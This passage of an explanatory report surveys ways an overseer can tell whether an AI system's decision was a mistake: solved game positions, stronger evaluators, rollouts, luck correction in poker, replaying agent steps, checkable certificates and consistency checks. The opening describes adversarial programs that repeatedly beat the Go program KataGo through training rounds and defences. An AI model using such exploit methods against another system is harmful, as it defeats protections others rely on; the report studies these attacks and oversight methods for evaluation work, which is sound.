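- **Training on examples of the attack.** KataGo's developers had already added such positions to its training, and the improved version resisted the original adversary. A retrained adversary beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found an unrelated trick that beat an earlier version in 91% of games at 512 positions per move.
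- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained one won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make some attacks harder.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, a design that KataGo does not use. It lost 78% of games to an adapted version of the attack.

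Defending against one fixed attack was easy, but none of the defences stopped new attacks. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, and people found them all about equally easy to answer. The programs seem to have learned the particular examples but not the general idea. In an August 2026 livestream, the Go champion Ke Jie said people could still beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even when giving the programs nine handicap stones, as 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports.

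### When an error is the better choice

The adversary beats KataGo with many moves that are presumably errors by the standard of perfect play, since even an amateur can punish them. That standard assumes an opponent who makes no mistakes. Against a fallible opponent, a player may do better with a move that would be a mistake according to a tablebase.

Suppose a chess player has a drawn position, and a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point. A safe move keeps the draw, and the opponent will still lose 10% of the time, so the move is worth 0.55 points on average. A risky move loses to one reply but wins against any other. If this opponent finds that reply 30% of the time, the risky move is worth 0.7 points on average. The tablebase marks the risky move as an error, but it is the better choice unless the opponent finds the reply more than 45% of the time.

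The two verdicts are based on the same definition of regret but different assumptions about what follows the move. An overseer applying the second verdict needs evidence about the opponent that was available before the move.

Perfect play is also a poor guide in a lost position, because every move loses and so none can be an error. Anderson and colleagues left such positions out of their data. KataGo probably began its match with Shin in a lost position, because Shin had a two-stone head start, so by the win-or-lose standard its strange third move was probably not a mistake. Counting the points lost, as Romein and Bal did in awari, would still separate better moves from worse ones, but it would not show which move was hardest for Shin to answer.

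A post on the chess site Lichess makes a similar complaint about reducing every position to a win, a draw or a loss. Its author redrew a game's usual evaluation graph using only those three outcomes. The new graph showed where a player had given up a win or a draw, but it was no help between those points.

### What carries over to unsolved problems

Error rates measured on solved positions do not apply to unsolved ones. The positions researchers can solve are small, late in the game or unusually tidy, and a program may be much better or worse on others. Leela made one mistake in 29,000 four-piece positions, but that is little evidence of how often it errs with 30 pieces on the board.

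The gap between a strong record and reliable performance in every case probably extends to systems outside Go, though how far is uncertain. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to achieve reliability, because the programs are far stronger than people and an attacker can only make legal moves. If they are right, other systems will be harder to protect. Wang and colleagues, however, acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The risk is greatest where someone profits from a system's mistakes, as in fraud detection or financial trading. Patients and drivers do not search for a program's weak points, but a rare combination of circumstances could still expose one by chance.

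The rules of chess define the whole problem, but outside games an exact solution is only as reliable as the description of the problem. For example, there are 120 ways to send five ambulances to five calls, and a computer can compare them all to prove which has the shortest total journey time, given a set of expected travel times. If those times are wrong, a dispatch program that seems to have made a mistake may have chosen a better assignment.

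Solved cases can still show whether a judge can be trusted on unsolved ones. Many Go players use KataGo to review their games. With a small search, it would have recommended a losing move in about six of Husna and Müller's 22 original puzzles, so a reviewer relying on it there would have marked some winning moves as mistakes.

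## Testing alternatives with stronger evaluators and repeated simulation

Most decisions can't be checked against a table of correct answers. An overseer can still estimate the value of a specific alternative and compare it with the estimated value of the machine's choice. Because both values are estimates, the alternative is evidence of a mistake only if its estimated value is higher by more than the likely error in the comparison.

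The estimates can come from a reference evaluator, a program or person whose scores the overseer uses to judge someone else's decisions. They can also come from rollouts, which are simulated continuations from the decision to its outcome.

### Scoring moves with a chess program

Chess programs score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's average centipawn loss over n moves is the average gap between the program's score for the best move it can find, a*, and its score for the move the player made, a:

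$$\text{ACPL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[E(a_i^*) - E(a_i)\right]$$

*Anatomy of a blunder* (Sadler, 2021) examines a game that Leela lost to Stockfish in a championship for chess programs. On move 78, Leela put its king in the corner. Stockfish's evaluation then rose from 0.52 to 0.92 pawns in its own favour, a loss of about 0.4 pawns for Leela. In Leela's place, Stockfish would have moved a rook.

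Sadler then ran a copy of Leela on the same position for 94 minutes. The copy spent 98.9% of its search on the king move and only 0.1% on the rook move, and the imbalance grew as the search went on. More time would probably not have led Leela to the rook move, but a program with a different design preferred it at once. Two moves later, Leela made a worse mistake after searching for only ten seconds. This time a longer search helped, and the copy found Stockfish's winning reply after examining about 8.4 million positions, compared with the 1.8 million Leela had examined during the game.

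A loss in centipawns does not always lead to a worse result. A player who is nine pawns ahead can usually lose one and still win, but the same loss in an even position may decide the game. Sadmine and colleagues calculated centipawn loss for four-piece endgames in which Leela's network gave up a win or a draw and Stockfish's did not. The loss averaged about four pawns, with a standard deviation of about 17. All of these moves were mistakes, so an overseer who flagged only losses above a fixed size would probably miss many of them.

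### When the evaluator is weaker than the player

In 2006, Guid and Bratko used a chess program called Crafty to rank 14 world champions by how far their moves fell short of the moves it rated best, as they describe in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*. Crafty was rated lower than many of the champions, and Riis doubted in *Computer analysis of world champions* that such a program could determine a player's strength. If a champion calculated further ahead than Crafty, the analysis would count some of the champion's best moves as errors.

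Guid and Bratko replied that the program only had to be accurate on average. According to ChessBase's *Computers choose*, they had evaluated more than 37,000 positions and expected small occasional errors to cancel out. Guid, Perez and Bratko later returned to the objection and argued that a program can rank players stronger than itself.

A chess program can be good enough to rank players but too weak to show that a particular move was a mistake. Suppose that Crafty's score for a single move is typically wrong by 50 centipawns in a random direction. Averaging over about 2,600 positions per champion reduces the random error to about 1 centipawn, but an overseer judging one move still faces the full 50-centipawn error. Averaging also does not remove a consistent bias. If Crafty undervalued long-term sacrifices, a champion who made many of them would rank too low however many games the researchers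 added.

A stronger evaluator reduces both problems. ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* describes how Jean-Marc Alliot, a computer scientist, analysed 26,000 games with Stockfish on a supercomputer. The ranking still relies on the assumption that Stockfish's moves are almost perfect.

Scoring individual moves also provides far more data than counting wins. Regan (2012) notes that a professional might play only 50 games in a year but make about 30 important decisions in each, or about 1,500 in total.

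### Rollouts and TD-Gammon's opening moves

A rollout replaces a single score with many simulated endings. To compare two backgammon moves, a program does the following:

1. It sets up the position that the first move leads to.
2. It plays both sides to the end of the game with random dice and records the points won or lost.
3. It repeats this thousands of times and averages the results.
4. It does the same for the second move and compares the two averages.

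The best-known early use of rollouts involved TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes how the program changed the way experts opened the game. Backgammon players race their checkers around the board in opposite directions. If a player lands on a point where the opponent has only one checker, that checker goes back to the far end.

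After an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, nearly all experts used the 1 to "slot", putting a lone checker on a valuable blocking point and hoping to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to split its two rearmost checkers, which is safer. In 1992, the player and writer Bill Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon that favoured the split. A few top players tried it and won tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared.

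Some people doubted these results because the early programs played "back games" badly. In a back game, a player holds points deep in the opponent's territory and waits for a late chance to hit. A player whose slotted checker is hit is more likely to end up in one, so the rollouts may have undervalued the slot. *Opening Rolls*, an online discussion of the results, gives the same warning.

*Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006) reports that the slot rose in value for all three rolls once programs had learned to play back games better. The split remained clearly better for 4-1 and slightly better for 5-1, but the slot became the better play for 2-1. TD-Gammon was therefore right to prefer the split for two of the three rolls. Its choice was also less novel than it seemed, because players had split with a 2-1 for at least 150 years before slotting became fashionable in the 1970s.

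### Why an imperfect program can compare two moves

TD-Gammon's estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although choosing between good moves often requires much finer distinctions. Tesauro explains that the errors for similar positions tend to be similar. If the program's estimate for a move is its true value V plus an error e, the estimated difference between moves a′ and a is

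$$\hat V(a') - \hat V(a) = V(a') - V(a) + \left[e(a') - e(a)\right]$$

Equal errors cancel, but the errors are unequal if one move leads more often to situations the program handles badly, as the slot did.

The same reasoning explains why experts came to trust rollouts by Expert Backgammon, a commercial program of only intermediate strength. According to Tesauro, they found its rollouts reliable for most ordinary positions, but less reliable for decisions about doubling the stakes.

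Rollouts could also overturn a unanimous expert opinion. In the final of the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that all three expert commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, and its rollout estimated the gain at nearly 0.1 points. Tesauro writes that most experts accepted this result. But TD-Gammon both suggested the alternative and played the rollout, so a weakness in its play could have affected both. A rollout by a different program would have been a more independent check.

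### How many rollouts are enough

Dice add a lot of noise. If the result of a single rollout has a standard deviation of σ and the overseer runs n rollouts of each move, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). To measure the difference to within m points with 95% confidence, the overseer needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

| Standard deviation of one rollout | Rollouts of each move for a margin of 0.1 | Rollouts of each move for a margin of 0.02 |
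|---|---|---|
| 1 point | about 770 | about 19,200 |
| 0.2 points | about 31 | about 770 |

Cutting the standard deviation to a fifth cuts the required number of rollouts to a twenty-fifth. Using the same dice rolls for both moves can reduce the noise, because a lucky roll tends to help both. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.5, half as many rollouts are enough.

When an overseer tests many alternatives, one may look better than the machine's move by chance. If the overseer tries 20 moves that are all exactly as good as the machine's, using separate rollouts for each, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one will appear better by more than the 95% margin. The overseer should therefore test the apparent winner again with new rollouts before calling the original move a mistake.

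### Taking the luck out of poker results

When the players are people, nobody can replay a decision 19,200 times. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands of two-player poker against a program called Claudico over seven days. Claudico lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, *AIVAT*, 2016). A later test of another program, Libratus, took 20 days and had a prize pool of $200,000 (*Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, 2026).

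AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) gets more information from each hand by correcting the result for luck. It needs a value function, a rough estimate of how many chips each situation is worth. Whenever a card is dealt, AIVAT subtracts the estimate for that card from the average estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt, then adds the difference to the result.

Suppose a helpful card comes one time in four and makes the program's position worth 40 chips, while any other card makes it worth −8. The average is 4 chips. If the helpful card comes, AIVAT deducts 36 chips from the program's result. Otherwise it adds 12. Over many hands, one deduction of 36 balances three additions of 12, so the corrections average zero. They would still average zero if the estimates of 40 and −8 were badly wrong. Poor estimates remove less luck, but they do not favour either player.

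AIVAT treats the program's own random choices in the same way. Good poker players vary their actions unpredictably, and a program's developers know how likely it is to bet or fold in each situation. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the program could have held, because the opponent could not see the program's cards and would have acted the same whatever they were.

Burch and colleagues tested this on a million hands that a program played against itself. The standard deviation per hand fell from 26.0 chips to 8.1, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. Correcting only for the cards lowered the standard deviation to 21.3. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, reports that a newer version cut variance 30-fold, making 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000.

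AIVAT estimates how well a program plays overall, so it can help show whether the program is better or worse than its opponent, but not which hands it misplayed. To judge a single decision, an overseer can apply the same kind of correction to the dice or cards in a rollout. Both methods require exact odds, which are available for a deck of cards but not for traffic or disease.

### Replaying an AI agent's decision

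Researchers now use a similar method on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. A checker compares the final records with the correct ones. When an agent fails, the simulator restores the exact state before a chosen step and carries out a different action. The same agent then continues from that point in five separate runs.

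The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the replacement, so the researchers also replay its original action five times from the same point. The score for the replacement is its success rate minus the success rate of the original. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this subtraction, a useless diagnosis would have seemed to fix more than a quarter of the failures.

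Canale and Soulis asked 13 language models to find the decisive mistake in 62 failed runs and replace it with one action. The best model's replacements raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 40 to 63. There were five runs that no model repaired, perhaps because some failures combine several mistakes.

In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the checker found that its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of the models rewrote the email at step 43. The agent had succeeded in one of five attempts with the original email. It succeeded in all five with seven of the new emails and in four of five with the other two. Another model selected the refund at step 42 as the mistake and raised it from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund and in none of five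 with the larger one.

The refund diagnosis was probably wrong, but five attempts are too few to be sure. If the two refunds had been equally good, a gap at least that large would have occurred by chance about one time in six.

Even if replacing a step repairs the run, the trouble may have begun at a different step. For example, an agent may skip the shop's policy at step 5 and issue the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could repair the run.

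A successful replacement also doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake ex ante. The models that proposed replacements saw the whole run, including information the agent found only later. The simulator also restored the actual state of the shop, including facts the agent had no way of knowing. An alternative that works in the simulator may therefore have been a poor choice given what the agent knew. To judge the decision ex ante, the overseer would have to limit the alternatives to those an agent could have chosen with the information it had, and test them in many versions of the shop that fit that information.

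Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the first of these limits in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*. Their agents answer questions by searching and reading, and the alternative action is based only on what the agent had seen before the decision. They replay a random sample of decisions and use the results to correct a program that predicts each decision's value with less computation. They tested the method on 2,000 decisions in a small artificial environment where they could calculate the exact value of each. On a scale where success scores 1 and failure 0, the typical error fell from 0.116 with the predictions alone to 0.067 when the replays were used to correct them.

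### Who acts after the decision

The value of a decision depends on what happens next, so every rollout needs a policy for the later choices. Meng and colleagues have the same agent finish both branches and note that the result depends on that agent. With a more capable agent, the other action might have led to a better result.

Medicine has the same problem. Suppose a drug works best with weekly blood tests and is dangerous without them. A rollout that assumes weekly tests would favour the drug, but one that assumes the clinic often misses them would not. To judge a prescription at such a clinic, the overseer should simulate what the clinic could be expected to do at the time. The overseer should simulate ideal care if the question is whether the drug could have been the best choice under those conditions.

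### When the simulator is wrong

A backgammon simulator can follow the rules exactly. Tesauro warned in 1995 that this advantage may disappear in areas such as robotics and finance, where a program may have only limited past data to learn from. The problem remains with AI agents. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what would have happened if a user had given an agent different instructions. The method can reproduce how the agent chooses its actions, but it only approximates the environment.

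More rollouts do not correct this kind of error. In the earlier ambulance example, the motorway took 10 minutes when clear and 30 when blocked, and the side streets always took 15. If a simulator is set so that crashes block the motorway 10% of the time, a million rollouts will give a very precise average of 12 minutes for the motorway. If the correct figure is 30%, the true average is 16 minutes and the side streets are faster.

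An overseer can test how much the verdict depends on such an assumption. Here the motorway is the better choice as long as the chance of a crash is below 25%. If the records suggest a chance between 5% and 15%, the verdict holds. If it could be between 10% and 40%, the overseer needs better traffic data before running more simulations.

### When no stronger evaluator exists

When a machine is already the best available at a task, no stronger program can check it, so the next best standard is human performance on the same task. METR, an evaluation organisation, tests AI models on tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people took. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in its original set. Kinniment,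 Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to the post's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

One difficulty is getting human results for comparison. The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained, and that measuring AI against human working time may eventually not be worth the effort. It suggests, as one substitute, having AI judges estimate how hard a task is, but an AI judge may share the errors of the system it is judging.

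METR also tested tasks that depend more on judgment. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The staff were probably right, but because their opinion was the standard, a design with a merit they failed to see would also have been judged bad, as AlphaGo's move 37 was at first.

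A stronger evaluator is less necessary when a decision leads quickly to an outcome that is easy to score. Expert Backgammon could help correct players who were better than it was, because the dice and the rules determined who won each simulated game. An overseer has much less evidence for judging a decision such as which line of research to pursue. A poor choice may take years to show, and by then nobody can go back to the same starting point and try the alternative.

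## Proofs of optimality that can be checked without understanding

Some programs can prove that their decision was the best available, so an overseer can verify it without a stronger program or any knowledge of how it was made. Such a program outputs a certificate with its answer, and a short, trusted program called a checker uses the certificate to confirm the answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) count more than 100 such algorithms in *Certifying Algorithms*.

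Suppose a program is asked to split 200 employees into two teams so that nobody shares a team with someone they are in conflict with, and it answers that this is impossible. There are about 10<sup>60</sup> possible splits, too many to try. But the program can prove its answer by outputting a ring with an odd number of people, each in conflict with the next. For example, if Ana is in conflict with Ben, Ben with Carla and Carla with Ana, two of the three must end up on the same team. The checker only has to look up each pair in the list of conflicts and count the people. The overseer has to understand why an odd ring makes the split impossible, but not how the program found the ring or why every impossible case contains one.

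If the checker accepts, the answer is correct even if the program that produced it is full of bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that write proofs, where the check is just as conclusive if the agent guessed the proof by luck. If the checker rejects, either the answer or the certificate is faulty, and the overseer can't tell which. A failed check is therefore a reason to distrust a decision, but it does not prove a mistake.

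The checker itself could have a bug. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) deals with this by proving mathematically that the checker is correct, which is usually much easier than proving it for the program that finds the answers.

### A linear programming example

Linear programming is a method for choosing quantities that maximise a total within a set of limits. Suppose a clinic is planning x vaccination sessions and y screening sessions for next week. It values a vaccination session at 3 points and a screening session at 2, so it wants to maximise 3x + 2y. There are three limits, and neither quantity can be negative:

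- The room is free for four sessions, so x + y ≤ 4.
- The clerk has six hours for paperwork. A vaccination session takes one hour and a screening session takes three, so x + 3y ≤ 6.
- There is enough vaccine for three sessions, so x ≤ 3.

A program proposes three vaccination sessions and one screening session, the plan (3, 1). It stays within every limit and scores 11. As a certificate, the program outputs the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each limit. The checker multiplies each limit by its number and adds the results:

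$$2(x+y) + 0(x+3y) + 1(x) \le 2\cdot 4 + 0\cdot 6 + 1\cdot 3$$

This simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11. The left side is the clinic's score, so no plan within the limits can score more than 11, and (3, 1) is optimal.

Suppose the machine had chosen (3, 0), which scores 9. The better plan proves that the regret of this choice is at least 2, and the multipliers prove that it is at most 2. The machine therefore lost exactly 2 points, which the overseer can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic.

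The same argument works for any linear program. Write A for the table of coefficients in the limits, b for the limits themselves and c for the value of each quantity. If the multipliers u are not negative and uᵀA is at least cᵀ in every position, then every permitted plan x satisfies

$$c^{T}x \le u^{T}Ax \le u^{T}b$$

Finding the multipliers that give the lowest bound is a second linear program, called the dual. A theorem guarantees that if the original problem has a best score, the lowest bound equals it, so a perfect certificate exists. The overseer doesn't need to know the theorem to check a particular certificate.

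Most linear programming software rounds its numbers, so the two totals may not match exactly. McConnell and colleagues describe a solution in which the software finds the answer quickly with rounded numbers, and the checker then recalculates it with exact fractions.

### Optimality gaps and the 85,900-city tour

A certificate can be useful even when it doesn't prove that a decision was optimal. If the clinic's program had only multiplied the first limit by 3, it would have shown that no plan can score more than 12. That would prove that the plan (3, 1) is at most 1 point below the best. The difference between a decision's value and the proven bound is called the optimality gap, and the decision's regret can't be larger than this gap.

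Gaps are common when the choices are yes or no, as in the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. To find a lower bound, a program can solve an easier version of the problem in which a tour may include half of a road. In a six-city example from McConnell and colleagues, the shortest real tour has length 10, but the easier version has a solution of length 9.

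A method called branch and bound closes the gap by splitting the problem. In the six-city example, the program divides all tours into those that use a particular road and those that don't, then solves the easier version separately for each group. The lower bound is 10 for both groups, so no tour can be shorter than 10. If a gap had remained in either group, the program would have split that group again.

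Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (2009) used this method on a much larger problem in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities*. The "cities" were points in a chip-design problem from Bell Laboratories (University of Waterloo, *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*). The best known tour was 142,382,641 units long, and the lower bound before any splitting was about 142,381,678. The gap of 963 units, or 0.0007%, would be small enough for almost any practical purpose.

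To prove that their tour was the shortest, the researchers split the problem into groups until every group had a lower bound above 142,382,640. All the distances were whole numbers, so no tour could be shorter than 142,382,641, the length of the one they had. The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time. Checking the certificate took about 569 hours, with a program of 6,646 lines. Nearly all of that time was spent on 826 of the inequalities used to calculate the bounds, because they matched no known type and the checker had to verify each one separately. Checking the bounds for the final groups took 70 seconds.

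A heuristic program, which searches for good tours without proving anything about them, had first found a tour of the same length. The certificate did not depend on how that program worked.

A long-standing record can still be beaten if it has not been proved optimal. The University of Waterloo reports that the best known tour for another problem, the World TSP, stood from February 2021 until October 2025, when Yuichi Nagata found one 44 metres shorter. The old tour was therefore not optimal, although its regret was probably unimportant because both tours are about 7.5 million kilometres long.

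### Proof logs

Logic solvers are programs that handle problems made up of yes-or-no choices. Many can record each step of their reasoning in a proof log, which a checker then replays one step at a time.

Suppose three towns are joined by three roads, and every road needs an ambulance station at one end or the other. Write x, y and z for the towns, with 1 for a station and 0 for none. The requirements are x + y ≥ 1, y + z ≥ 1 and x + z ≥ 1. A solver proposes two stations and has to prove that one is not enough. Its log needs only two steps:

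1. Add the three requirements, which gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≥ 3.
2. Divide by 2 and round up, which gives x + y + z ≥ 2.

Rounding the bound up from one and a half stations to two is valid because the number of stations is a whole number. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving* (2025) lists both kinds of step among the rules of VeriPB, a common format for such logs.

Logs are valuable because even widely used solvers make mistakes. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) notes repeated reports of wrong answers from fast solvers that round their numbers. Exact solvers avoid this problem but are slower, by a factor of about eight in one comparison. The researchers found that methods based on yes-or-no reasoning could compete with an exact solver and produce a certificate.

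Researchers have begun to apply proof logs to planning, where a program chooses a sequence of steps. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates that many planning programs could produce with little extra work, but says that proving plans optimal is still at an early stage. *PBLean* (2026) connects VeriPB to Lean, a system in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. Lean can then confirm both the solver's reasoning and the translation of the original problem into yes-or-no constraints.

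### Why some decisions have no short certificate

A tour shorter than 100 kilometres is itself a short proof that such a tour exists, but no single tour can prove that none exists, because that claim is about all possible tours.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a proof. A proof is "short" if its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Linear programming is in both classes, because a good plan proves a "yes" and a set of multipliers proves a "no". The travelling salesman question is in NP, but most experts expect that it is not in coNP. If they are right, then for some sets of cities, every proof that the best tour is optimal is extremely long, whatever method the program uses.

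This limit applies to the hardest cases. The certificate for the 85,900-city tour fits in a compressed file of 8.1 megabytes. But an overseer can't assume that a program can always justify a correct decision in a form that anyone has time to check. When a written proof would be too long, a checker can sometimes still reach a reliable verdict by questioning the program that makes the claim. This idea also inspired AI debate.

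### AI systems that supply certificates

AI agents now rewrite optimisation problems to make them easier to solve. If an agent accidentally drops a limit, the new version may be much easier, so the mistake can look like a success. *RPX* (Bai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for these rewrites. The agent's certificate has to show how to turn any permitted solution of the original problem into a permitted solution of the new one that is at least as good, and how to do the same in the other direction. If both conversions work, the two problems have the same best possible result.

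In one example, a company can send up to two units of goods through two links in a row and earns 2 for each unit. Opening the first link costs 1 and opening the second costs 2. An agent replaces these two decisions with a single decision about whether to open both for 3. The new version leaves out plans that open only one link, but those plans waste money because nothing gets through. The best profit is 1 in both versions.

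The researchers tested RPX on AI-written versions of 240 standard problems, some with more than a million variables. It accepted a certificate for each, in a median time of 0.3 seconds, and rejected all 12,544 certificates known to be invalid. The researchers prepared the certificates after selecting the rewritten problems, so the perfect score does not measure how often the agent's first attempt was right. The checking times also exclude the work of producing the certificates.

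Language models usually explain their answers in ordinary prose, which this kind of checker can't verify. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to translate its convoluted solution into a checkable form. The translator has to keep the original answer, so it can't correct a mistake. Ideally, a verifier would accept every translation of a correct solution and reject every false proof. Training aims at that goal but cannot guarantee it as a mathematical proof can.

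### Mathematical proofs that nobody has understood

A formal proof in mathematics is one that someone, usually with a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that encodes the prime numbers. He produced the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it as code for the Lean theorem prover, without an accompanying paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

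The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks:

1. **The statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it carefully.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people confirmed this on their own machines.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem with the one in Mathlib, in case the code had altered it.
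4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted it, which makes it very unlikely that the proof exploits a bug in any one of them.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Mathematicians could therefore be more confident in the proof Alpöge released, though nobody had understood it, than in Masullo's, which people could read.

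An overseer who receives a certified decision with a plausible explanation has proof that the decision is optimal, but not that the explanation is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe a similar case in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They compared the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow and found that the two do not correspond. The formal proof can still be correct, but it does not show that the written argument is.

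Many mathematicians are dissatisfied with proofs they can't follow. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but considers this "basically an appeal to authority", because he has not convinced himself that they are true. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports Akshay Venkatesh's concern that AI could deprive mathematicians of the direct experience of understanding. But Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that writing formal proofs deepens understanding. He bases this on years of writing them himself, which is very different from receiving 17 million lines of finished code.

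Understanding is one of the main things mathematicians want from a proof. An overseer who only wants to know whether a decision was a mistake does not need that understanding, but would need it to work out why a faulty program failed.

### When the formal statement misses the real aim

A certificate proves that a decision is best for a stated problem, so someone still has to check that the problem is stated correctly. This can be difficult even in mathematics. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version that looks correct but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

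An expert can easily see that mistake in two lines of code, but a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Outside mathematics, the statement may leave out something that matters. Suppose the clinic's overseer didn't know that only four nurse shifts were available next week, and that a vaccination session takes one shift and a screening session two. The plan (3, 1) would need five shifts, so it is impossible. Since sessions come in whole numbers, the best remaining plan is (3, 0), which seemed to have lost 2 points. The overseer would have wrongly concluded that choosing (3, 0) was a mistake, even though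 the certificate contained no error.

A delivery route can be provably the shortest and still keep a driver out for longer than the law allows. OptaPlanner's *Traveling salesman*, a guide to planning software, notes that in practice finding the shortest route is often only part of a larger problem that includes, for example, employees' shifts.

In medicine, law and management, people often can't agree on a formal statement of the problem. A doctor choosing between surgery and drugs has to weigh extra years of life against pain and the risk of dying in the operation, and two patients with identical test results may weigh them differently. The bail judges are told to minimise misconduct while releasing most defendants, but not how many people it is worth detaining to prevent one missed court date. If someone gave a program that number, it could prove which defendants to release, but the proof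 would not justify the number or the risk estimates.

A certificate can sometimes settle whether a decision was a mistake even when people don't agree on how to weight the objectives. *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that produces certificates for problems with several objectives. The program finds the results that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another, and proves that it has missed none.

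In the clinic's original problem, without the nurse limit, (3, 0) fails this test because (3, 1) offers the same number of vaccination sessions and one more screening session. Choosing (3, 0) was therefore a mistake if screening has any value. The plan (3, 1) is also better than two screening sessions alone if a screening session is worth less than three vaccination sessions. Managers who disagree about the exact values can still accept the same verdict if all their values fall within that range. If one of them thinks a screening session is worth four vaccination sessions, they disagree about the clinic's purpose, and a certificate can't resolve that.

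## Finding contradictions between a system's decisions

Most programs supply no certificate, but an overseer can still ask a program several related questions and check whether its answers could all be correct. Software testers developed this method for programs whose correct output nobody knows. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called such programs "non-testable" in 1982, because testers normally compare a program's output with the right answer.

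The testers' solution, metamorphic testing, compares a program's outputs with one another. A tester may not know the sine of 40 degrees, but knows from trigonometry that it equals the sine of 140 degrees. If a program returns 0.643 for one and 0.766 for the other, it has a bug, and the tester can report it without knowing which value is right.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, apply the method to AI systems whose decisions people can't judge directly. Their rule has two parts. P is a relation between the inputs x that a person can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers y:

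$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)\implies Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

If a program's outputs break a rule that correct outputs must satisfy, at least one of them is wrong. Suppose a program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team can't win the cup without surviving the group stage, so its chance of surviving can't be lower than its chance of winning. At least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, even though nobody knows the true chances.

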